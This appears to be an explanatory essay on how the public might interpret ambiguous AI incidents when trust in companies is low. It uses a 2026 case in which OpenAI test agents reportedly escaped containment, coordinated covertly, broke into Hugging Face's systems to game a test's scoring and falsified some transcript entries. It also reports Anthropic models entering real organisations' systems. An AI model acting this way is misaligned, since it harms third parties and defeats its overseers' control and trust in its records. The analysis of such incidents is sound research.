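# How the Public Will Explain the First Serious AI Incidents When Trust Is Low

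## What makes an AI incident serious, ambiguous and "first"

An AI incident is a harmful or alarming event involving an AI system, and it is ambiguous when the known facts fit several explanations of its cause. The system may have acted against its makers' wishes, the company may have been careless, or somebody may be lying about what happened. People usually settle on an explanation well before any inquiry publishes its findings, and their choice affects whom they blame and which laws they support.

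The fullest example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July 2026, reporting in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in, which happened during a test.

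### The break-in

AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) got out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score well on a test. Published accounts differ on some dates. The most detailed are OpenAI's later technical report and an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

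OpenAI's technical report dates the start of this activity to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found an unsanctioned way to communicate with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

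The visible harm was small. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### Event, account and explanation

The event, the official account and the explanation are easy to confuse. The event is what the agents did on those machines in July. An official account is what a company, an agency or an appointed investigator publishes about the event. An explanation is what a member of the public believes about why it happened, and it may draw on all, part or none of the official account.

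The several accounts of the event changed over the summer. The companies' first statements, Hugging Face's on 16 July and OpenAI's on 21 July, described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's statement also credited its own security team with discovering the activity. According to the technical report, the alert that set off the response came on 19 July and concerned other conduct by agents inside OpenAI's network, and staff saw the link to Hugging Face only on 20 July. Both versions can be true, but a reader who remembers only the first will feel that the story has changed when they read the second.

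A person can also accept only part of an account. Someone can believe that OpenAI's models broke in and still think that carelessness allowed it, that the company arranged it, or that worse things happened too. Ambiguity in this sense depends on who knows which facts at the time, and it can shrink within days.

### Six explanations

Most explanations people can propose after such an event fall into six categories. These differ in what evidence would support them and equally in who could produce that evidence.

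| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Who is in a position to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model acted against its makers' intentions | Instructions that ruled the conduct out; logs in which the model goes ahead regardless | The developer, and any reviewers it lets in |
| The company was negligent | Earlier warnings; decisions to carry on; missing safeguards that a careful firm would have had | The developer and its staff; courts or regulators that can demand records |
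| It was an ordinary security or engineering failure | A wrong setting or software flaw that accounts for the event without unusual conduct by the model | The developer, its suppliers, the victim's engineers |
| It was a publicity stunt | Plans made beforehand; a victim who knew | The developer and any accomplice |
| A worse event is being hidden | Withheld or deleted records; insiders who talk; other victims | The developer, its staff, the other victims |
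| A hostile person or state did it | Traces that lead to an outside operator | The victim, security firms, police and intelligence agencies |

For five days, the last of these was the natural reading. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker", reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and considered whether the intruder had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. These guesses were reasonable but wrong, as the two companies discovered when they compared their separate records. Files that OpenAI had recovered contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, and an OpenAI server name appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation.

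The evidence that the model acted against instructions is fairly strong. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions permitted agents only one way of solving each task, and that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds before joining it. But the laboratory could still have been negligent if it had reason to expect the model to defy its instructions. Most of the evidence for negligence comes from OpenAI's own chronology. Around 26 May, one internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. Security tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the activity that led to Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have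 triggered an earlier response. It is harder to judge whether a careful company would have acted on them in June, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the safeguards were adequate.

An ordinary failure can look much the same from outside. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models, also under test, entered the systems of real organisations. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. Anthropic classed these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its fit with what its makers intend. An outsider who knew only that a laboratory's AI had broken into another firm could not have told the two companies' cases apart.

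The victim called the police before it knew whom it was reporting, which makes it harder to argue that the incident was a stunt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) granted that people had dismissed earlier examples of models cheating as contrived, but found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected this one. Still, the company's announcement stressed "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. A company might publish the same announcement whether the incident was an accident or staged.

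The explanation a company can do least to refute is that it is hiding a worse event, because any disclosure covers only some periods and some systems. OpenAI set the dates of the outside inquiry at 26 June to 13 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed an earlier episode in September, only after the press had uncovered it. This is good evidence that OpenAI had left something out, but much weaker evidence that what it left out was worse.

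### Serious by which measure

Whether the break-in was serious depends on the definition, and legal definitions differ. The EU's AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A pedestrian's death under a self-driving car, such as the one in Arizona in 2018, readily fits this definition. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot fits only if the conversation at least indirectly led to the death, and the family and the company would disagree about whether it did.

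The Hugging Face break-in fits only if the data exposure amounts to a breach of rights or serious harm to property. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market, which seems to describe the model behind most of the agents, though not GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers were contesting the Act's reach in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and that formal probes were possible that month.

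American state laws use a different threshold. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", a term that Arnold and Llerena explain all three states define identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, which in the most severe category means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit them, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it far from clear that the break-in met all these conditions. Mission Local reported that a California emergency-services official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". A fatal crash caused by an ordinary driving system would normally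 fall outside these laws, because its maker is not the kind of developer they cover.

Other observers had no such difficulty. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in a public monitor, classifies the break-in as an incident that led to harm. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. In *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, Basu (2026) ranked the break-in among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

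Much of this disagreement comes from using "serious" for two different properties. An incident can be serious because of the damage it does, or because it gives people reason to expect greater damage from the same source. An incident that people take in the second way is a warning shot. Deaths linked to chatbots are grave as damage, but they happen in private, one at a time, and the public may not learn of them all at once. The break-in did little damage and was alarming mainly for what it implied about later, more capable models. Either property is enough to make an incident serious when the question is how the public will explain it. The difference still matters because damage can be counted, whereas how strongly an incident signals future damage depends on its explanation. If a wrong setting caused the break-in, it is poor evidence about what future models will do.

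### First of what

Calling an incident the "first" means nothing without specifying the kind of event, and almost any event is a first if the category is narrow enough. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published when the source of the intrusion was still unknown, called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Arnold and Llerena called it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. A pedestrian's death in 2018 came earlier but belongs to a different category, as do deaths linked to chatbots.

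"First" can also mean the first to happen, the first to be noticed or the first to become widely known. Hugging Face's chief executive called the break-in "possibly the first of its kind", but the earliest of Anthropic's three cases dates from April. Anthropic learned of it only in late July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The event that people remember as the first can therefore be the one that led to the discovery of earlier ones. Public explanation depends on the first case of a recognisable kind to become widely known, because people have no earlier, settled case to compare it with.

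### Why AI failures are unusually ambiguous

Police investigating a fatal crash can examine the road and the car and question witnesses, but after the break-in, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence that could separate one explanation from another. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders did not know in July: how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how the company detected the breach and how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before. Mandatory reporting might not have made the answers public. California's statute exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

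Even with access to the records, a system's reasons are hard to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents had understood the activity to be unethical and joined in anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. OpenAI had also said that the models were after the test's solutions, but the inquiry found that the models were chiefly interested in how the test was scored.

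The later findings rest on far more evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledged its weaknesses. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, in what looked like small experiments. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to read most of it, and they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. Even an intact transcript can be ambiguous. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model's reasoning moved from suspecting that its targets were real to concluding that they were simulated, which a reader may see as an honest mistake or a rationalisation.

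The phrase "it acted on its own" can accurately describe what an AI system did and still fail to excuse the company behind it. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes two experts who interpreted the phrase differently. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, took it as a description. He said that, as far as anyone could tell, the system had done the hack "all by itself", with more autonomy than he had seen in any such operation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, took it as an excuse that drew blame away from the company, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. He was right about the safeguards. OpenAI says it disabled some of them so that the test would measure what the models could really do. But Cools also said that the system had followed specific instructions, and the inquiry's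 findings count against that.

An outsider also can't correct for this by assuming that a company will always blame its model. Anthropic attributed its own cases mainly to the set-up, which reflects badly on its engineering but well on the product it sells. OpenAI's first account focused on what its models had done, which drew attention away from the staff who ran the test and advertised how capable the models were. Each explanation helped the company as well as hurting it, so it is weaker evidence of candour than an admission from which the company had nothing to gain.

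## Trust: how disbelief in the source changes what evidence shows

A company's statement about its own incident is evidence only to the extent that the company would have said something different if the facts had been different. Outsiders can rarely check this directly because the company usually holds the records, so they rely on what they already think of the company.

### The parts of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to that person, whether or not they can monitor or control it. The paper is about people at work, but its definition also suits members of the public who will never see inside an AI laboratory.

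This willingness depends partly on how the truster judges the other party's ability, integrity and goodwill. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, such as keeping one's word. Goodwill, which Mayer and colleagues called benevolence, is a wish to do the truster good that goes beyond the other party's own profit. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most when they know little about the other party.

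Which part of trust a person finds missing should affect which explanation they favour. Someone who thinks a laboratory is honest but clumsy has reason to suspect negligence or an ordinary engineering failure. Someone who thinks it is skilled but dishonest will find a publicity stunt or a hidden disaster more plausible, since both take some competence. The break-in at Hugging Face reflected badly on OpenAI's ability to contain its models but was, in a way, evidence that it could build capable ones.

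Distrust is the expectation that a source will mislead or harm you, which is different from doubting its accuracy. People doubt a weather forecaster with a poor record, but the forecasts still carry some information, and three such forecasters who work separately and agree provide much more. Statements from a distrusted source don't add up in the same way because the same motive may lie behind all of them, so a fourth press release adds little to the first. More data can settle a doubt, but it can overcome distrust only if it comes from a source that the distrusted party doesn't control.

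### Whom people trusted in 2026

"Trust in AI" covers several things, including trust in what a chatbot says and trust in an AI system to act. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that between 63 and 70 percent at least somewhat trusted chatbots to give accurate information about health, law, elections, climate change and public services. They trusted experts more on every topic, and newspapers and television less. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel and were probably more at ease with technology than most people. In the same month, the polling company YouGov found that only 18 percent of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. YouGov's figure is the better guide to how people will react to an incident like the break-in, because an agent may act when nobody is watching,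 while a user can check a chatbot's answer.

Neither figure concerns the companies. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in their leaders. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) uses surveys by the research company Morning Consult on the industry and its brands. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, covers all kinds of businesses that use AI. Ludwig's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center figure.

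| Source | When and whom | What the pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September; US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| Ludwig | November; US adults | Confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% confident, the lowest of the groups tested |
| Laughlin | 6 May; 1,048 US adults | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | "No" ahead of "yes" by 14 points |
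| Laughlin | March and April; US adults | Trust in OpenAI to do the right thing | A lot 13%, some 19%, not much 11%, not at all 12%, no opinion 44% |
| Gallup | 2026; US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 |

Trust is low on most of these measures, but how low depends heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. In Morning Consult's spring poll, more people trusted OpenAI than distrusted it. The break-in came between the two polls and may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably explains much of it. Morning Consult recorded "don't know" as an answer, and 44 percent gave it. Almost everyone in the Quinnipiac poll chose a degree of trust, and some of the 45 percent who chose "none" may have had no settled view of any particular company.

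Much of what the polls record could therefore be doubt or unfamiliarity rather than distrust in the strict sense. Laughlin found that 12 percent of Americans agreed that AI companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, while 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies. Most people endorsed neither statement. The answers also differ across the parts of trust. Twenty-four percent called the companies innovative and their technology impressive (ability), but only 13 percent thought them upfront about limitations and risks (integrity), and the same share thought them sincerely interested in limiting harm (goodwill).

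In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure comes from a probability sample of 1,320 adults in June and July, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. It is the survey's closest result on trust in companies, which has no question of its own, and people can give that answer whether they distrust the companies, the government or both. The survey is more useful for showing how firm opinions are. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the respondents twice, about four months apart, and their views on whether AI would be good or bad for the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that nobody had shifted relative to anyone else. People bring real opinions to an incident, but many of them can still change.

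Americans who disbelieve the companies don't necessarily believe the government. On the question about using AI responsibly, the federal government scored 28 points below zero, twice as far below as AI companies, and news organisations scored 22 below. Universities and hospitals scored close to zero. That question was about how institutions use AI, so a person who rated a federal agency poorly might still believe its report on someone else's failure. Scientists are in a better position. Kikuchi (2026) reported for Pew in January, in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, that most Americans trusted scientists to act in the public's best interests, although fewer did than before the pandemic.

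In a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults by the polling company Ipsos, presented in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The figure was 39 percent in Britain and 81 percent in Singapore, and the average was 54 percent. The wording mattered here too. When Pew asked Americans the same year about regulating AI "effectively", 44 percent trusted their government to do it. Companies did slightly worse than governments overall. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 48 percent trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe.

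Britain is closer to the American pattern. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* cites research in which 51 percent of the public did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest and 84 percent worried that the government would put the sector's needs first. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms in autumn 2026, though they thought far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. Trust is often higher outside the English-speaking countries and parts of Europe. Laughlin put net trust in ChatGPT, the share who trust it minus the share who don't, at 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 21 in Japan, against 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. An OpenAI statement about an incident would therefore reach a much more trusting audience in Nigeria than in Canada.

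### What a reassuring statement is worth

Bayes' rule gives an exact account of how much a statement should move a listener who doesn't fully trust the speaker. For each explanation H and piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

The listener multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of hearing this statement if that explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The statement multiplies the odds between any two explanations by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement under one divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the statement can't help the listener choose between them.

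An imagined listener considers three explanations for a break-in by an AI system, with these invented probabilities: negligence (0.5), a model that acted against its makers' intentions (0.3), and a publicity stunt (0.2). The company announces that the model acted on its own. The listener thinks a company would very probably say this if it were true or if it had staged the break-in. A negligent company would be only a little less likely to say it, since a few would admit fault or keep quiet. The company could instead have admitted to carelessness, which would have been against its own interest.

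| Explanation | Starting belief | Chance of "the model acted on its own" | Belief after hearing it | Chance of an admission of carelessness | Belief after hearing that instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Model acted against its makers' intentions | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Publicity stunt | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the announcement, the products are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.18, which sum to 0.80, so the probability of negligence is 0.35 divided by 0.80, or 0.44. The listener's view has changed only slightly, and negligence still seems the most likely explanation. The announcement also doesn't change how likely the stunt seems relative to the rogue model, because the listener expected the same words in both cases.

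The admission raises the same listener's probability of negligence from 0.50 to 0.91. The listener doesn't have to think the company is honest for this to happen, and gives a negligent company only a 0.40 chance of confessing. The admission is strong evidence because an innocent company would almost never make it. It is eight times as probable under negligence as under a rogue model, and twenty times as probable as under a stunt.

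In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read arguments about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the authorities should have less power, but when he argued against his own interest, for more power, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor or more so.

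An admission may not reduce suspicion that the company is hiding something worse, however. Suppose the listener gives this fourth explanation a starting probability of 0.10 and scales the other three down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. A company hiding a worse event might confess to carelessness to close the matter, so the listener gives an admission the same probability, 0.40, under this explanation as under plain negligence. After the admission, negligence rises from 0.45 to 0.76, but the hidden event also rises, from 0.10 to 0.17. The admission counts against explanations under which a false confession would be foolish, and hiding a worse event is not one of them.

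### How two listeners can move apart

The result depends most on how likely the listener thinks the company would be to make the same announcement under each explanation, and sensible people can differ on this. A second listener might start with the same beliefs but trust the company more. This listener thinks it would say "the model acted on its own" with probability 0.9 if that were true, but only 0.1 if it had been negligent and 0.05 if it had staged the event. For this listener, the announcement lowers the probability of negligence from 0.50 to 0.15 and raises the probability of a rogue model from 0.30 to 0.82.

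A third listener is more suspicious than the first. This listener thinks a company whose model had escaped its control would be reluctant to frighten its customers and would announce the escape only half the time, while a negligent company or one running a stunt would welcome the excuse and make the same announcement with probability 0.9. After the announcement, this listener's probability of negligence rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The second and third listeners started with the same beliefs about the incident and correctly applied the same rule to the same announcement, but the second now thinks the company probably wasn't negligent, while the third thinks negligence is more likely than before.

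Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* that the same evidence can't push two people in opposite directions if they consider only the hypothesis and the evidence, and agree on how probable the evidence is under each possibility. It can when another belief, such as whether the source is honest, affects how they interpret it. After an AI incident, people nearly always have such a belief.

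A statement can also divide people over how much to trust the speaker. For example, two people might each give the company an even chance of being frank, where a frank company denies negligence only when it was not negligent and an evasive one always denies it. The first person starts with the probability of negligence at 0.2 and the second at 0.8. A denial lowers these to 0.11 and 0.67. It also lowers their trust in the company's frankness, from 0.50 to 0.44 for the first person and to 0.17 for the second, who thought a frank company would probably have admitted negligence.

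The loss carries over to whatever the company says next. If *t* is the probability that the company is frank, its denial of any further charge has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) in favour of innocence, which is 1.8 for the first person and only 1.2 for the second. When *t* is zero, the ratio is 1 and a denial is no evidence at all. In this simple model, an admission is conclusive whenever *t* is above zero, because only a frank company ever makes one. Low trust makes an admission more surprising but doesn't weaken it as evidence.

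### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, argued that people build trust slowly but can lose it in an instant. He called this the asymmetry principle and gave several reasons for it. Bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are specific and visible, whereas good management mostly means that nothing happens. People also give bad events more weight, and they find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust also tends to persist because people avoid those they distrust and so miss the experiences that might change their minds.

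His survey evidence came from 103 college students, who read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their community. They marked whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how strongly from 1 to 7. Items that lowered trust, such as officials covering up a safety problem, drew far more of the highest ratings than items that raised it, such as a year without reported problems. The only positive item with a strong effect was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to close the plant. Such a board would take that decision out of the managers' hands, so residents would have less need to trust them.

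Some of this asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule, because bad news can be more informative than good news even to someone with no bias toward it. Suppose a well-run plant has a 95 percent chance of a quiet year and a badly run one 80 percent, and that inspectors discover a cover-up in 1 percent of years at a well-run plant and 15 percent at a badly run one. Someone who starts undecided and hears of a quiet year should put the chance that the plant is well run at 0.54. If they hear of a cover-up instead, they should put it at 0.06, and it would then take about sixteen quiet years to bring it back to 0.5.

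Later research found that the asymmetry depends on who is judging and what the news is. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, gave 396 people in Britain a similar task about genetically modified food. Negative events again had more effect overall, but the pattern varied with people's existing views of the technology, and a good part of it came from respondents giving more weight to news that fitted those views. Slovic's students may have found bad news about a nuclear plant convincing partly because they already disliked nuclear plants. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that the asymmetry was greater for concrete events than for general policies, and greater for a more dangerous industry than for a less dangerous one. An AI break-in is a concrete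 event in an industry that many people think dangerous, so the asymmetry should be strongest for incidents of this kind.

All three studies relied on people's predictions of how invented news would change their trust, which may not match their reactions to real news. Actual trends in trust look less lopsided, with trust falling at about the same pace as it had risen. Laughlin tracked average net trust in ten AI brands, which rose from about 6 points at the start of 2025 to 12 in October, then slipped to 8.5 by April 2026 after a run of bad headlines about layoffs, chatbots and mental health, and faked images. But an average across ten brands would obscure the effect of one scandal at one company, so this is evidence only against the view that trust in the whole industry collapses easily.

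### How far people depart from the model

Everything so far assumes that listeners want the right answer. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished that aim from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and argued that this wish affects which memories and rules of inference people use. But people also want to feel objective, so they reach their preferred conclusion only when they can build a case for it that would seem reasonable to someone else. An ambiguous AI incident gives them plenty of material for such a case.

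In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read two studies on whether the penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better done. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents more opposed.

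The first of these results is weak evidence of bias. A person with good grounds for a belief should suspect the methods of a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist suspects the equipment when an experiment breaks a well-tested law. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this point about much of the field in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). They argued that experiments comparing Democrats with Republicans usually compare people who differ in prior beliefs as well as loyalties, and that prior beliefs alone could produce the result. If a Democrat and a Republican disagree about whether an AI company is lying, the cause may be party loyalty, or they may have read different things about the company for years.

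The second result, that attitudes grew more extreme, has not held up well. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey, Bane and Dowd, 1993) found this effect when people reported how much their attitudes had changed, but not when it compared attitudes measured before and after. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, that randomly assigned the evidence people saw. People moved somewhat toward the evidence, whichever side they had started on. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections of politicians' statements on 52 issues with more than 10,000 Americans and found almost no cases in which a correction strengthened the mistaken belief.

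Better evidence for motivated reasoning comes from an experiment in which prior beliefs could not explain the result. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked people politically charged factual questions and had them give a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Each person then read a message that the answer was above, or below, that number. The source of the message either always told the truth or always lied, and the person had to estimate which. Since each person considered "above" and "below" equally likely, the direction of the message gave them no evidence about the source's honesty. People still tended to trust the source more when the message favoured their party.

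Thaler measured trust in the source itself, which also determines how strongly a company's statement counts as evidence. The distortion comes from people's guesses about who would say what, and they may reason correctly from those guesses. Together, the experiments suggest that most listeners will shift their beliefs toward what strong evidence about an AI incident supports, but by different amounts, and that those with a stake in the answer will misjudge the source.

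It is less clear how many people have such a stake in AI. The death penalty and gun control have divided Americans for decades, whereas nearly half of Americans had no opinion on OpenAI in spring 2026. But opinion may be starting to divide along party lines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults, a nonrandom sample weighted to match the population. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46 percent, about the same as in late 2024, but it had fallen from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and risen from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Party loyalty could explain these shifts, but so could a reasonable change of mind about whose interests the industry now serves, and the poll can't distinguish between the two.

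Bayes' rule provides one test of an individual listener. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news. In the example with three explanations, the listener gave a probability of 0.22 to the company admitting carelessness, and an admission would have raised the probability of negligence to 0.91. If the company makes no admission, the probability of negligence has to fall, in this case to 0.38. Even a deeply distrustful listener who would count a confession as evidence of negligence must count the lack of one as at least slight evidence against it. Someone who grows more suspicious whether the company confesses, denies everything or stays silent is no longer treating its response as evidence.

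## Conspiracy explanations: when a failure is taken for a plot

People can have good reasons to believe in a plot, although the popular picture of a conspiracy theorist is someone who grows more suspicious whatever a company says. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a relatively small group of people acting in secret. This definition leaves open whether the theory is true. The plotters don't have to be all-powerful, and Keeley observed that they need secrecy because others could stop them if they acted openly.

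Under this definition, "OpenAI staged the break-in at Hugging Face" is a conspiracy theory, as are "the company is hiding something worse" and "a foreign intelligence service did it". A charge of negligence is not, because people can be careless without agreeing on anything or keeping it secret. It becomes one if the accuser adds that managers agreed to bury warnings they had received. Someone who only suspects a cover-up thinks it likely enough to be worth checking, but may still consider an accident more probable. Accounts of conspiracies that investigators have proved, such as Watergate, are still explanations by secret plot, though hardly anyone calls them conspiracy theories anymore.

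The definition is slightly harder to apply to AI agents. If software can belong to a group that acts in secret, then the best-supported account of the break-in, in which hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, is itself a conspiracy theory.

Psychologists have often used "conspiracy theory" in a narrower sense. The Psychologist, a British magazine, cites the historian Richard Hofstadter's description of belief in a vast and almost supernaturally effective international network bent on evil. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* points out that most research treats conspiracy theories as irrational, although politicians and business people do coordinate in secret for their own benefit. Studies of people who think NASA faked the moon landings may therefore be a poor guide to people who suspect a technology company of leaving an incident out of its report.

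### When belief in a plot becomes unreasonable

Karl Popper accepted that conspiracies happen but thought that few succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intended, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. Keeley looked for a feature to separate the theories nobody should believe from the rest. He listed several features that bad theories share: they contradict an official account, attribute evil intentions to the plotters, connect events that seem unrelated, and concern closely guarded secrets. True theories about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair have all of these features too, so he concluded that no test can rule out a conspiracy theory in advance.

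Bad theories also rely on what Keeley called errant data, which are facts that the official account leaves unexplained or seems to contradict. His main example was the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Timothy McVeigh, whom a jury later convicted, drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems odd for a man who had planned a massacre. A theory that federal agents framed him explains both the missing plates and everything the official account explains, so it looks stronger. But witnesses misremember, reporters make mistakes and criminals do stupid things, so even a true account will leave some reported facts unexplained. The shifting official accounts of the Hugging Face break-in supplied plenty of errant data.

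Keeley argued that a conspiracy theory's need for ever more distrust should count against it. Critics often complain instead that such theories are unfalsifiable, because believers treat missing evidence as a sign of a cover-up. Keeley thought this was the wrong test. Unlike a physicist studying neutrinos, someone investigating Richard Nixon had to allow that Nixon might be trying to avoid detection, and a strict demand for falsifiability would have ended the Watergate inquiry too early. The Oklahoma City theory shows how the distrust grows. At first it involved only a few agents of one bureau. When the FBI found no such plot, believers had to include the FBI, and when reporters found none, they had to include the press. Each addition makes it harder to explain why nobody has confessed, and a person who distrusts every institution that gathers facts has little left to base any belief on.

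Philosophers disagree about how general this lesson is. Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, adopt a distinction that Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor drew in 2010. Generalists think that conspiracy theories can be judged as a class and that the class is suspect, while particularists think that each theory must be judged on its own evidence. Keeley's failure to find an advance test favours the particularists, but his argument about spreading distrust gives a general reason to abandon theories that have long gone unconfirmed. Dentith (2016) took the particularist side and disputed the claim that conspiracy theories are unlikely before anyone has looked at the evidence. That low estimate depends on the definition, since conspiracies are common if the term covers ordinary corporate and political secrecy.

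Lee Basham, another philosopher, objected that Keeley's argument assumes public institutions deserve trust, which is often what is in dispute. The answer to his objection depends on how independent those institutions are. If five bodies gathered their own evidence and agree, a doubter has to suppose five separate failures or one very large plot. But the doubter only has to suppose that the accused company selected its records badly if all five bodies relied on them.

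### A stunt and a hidden disaster

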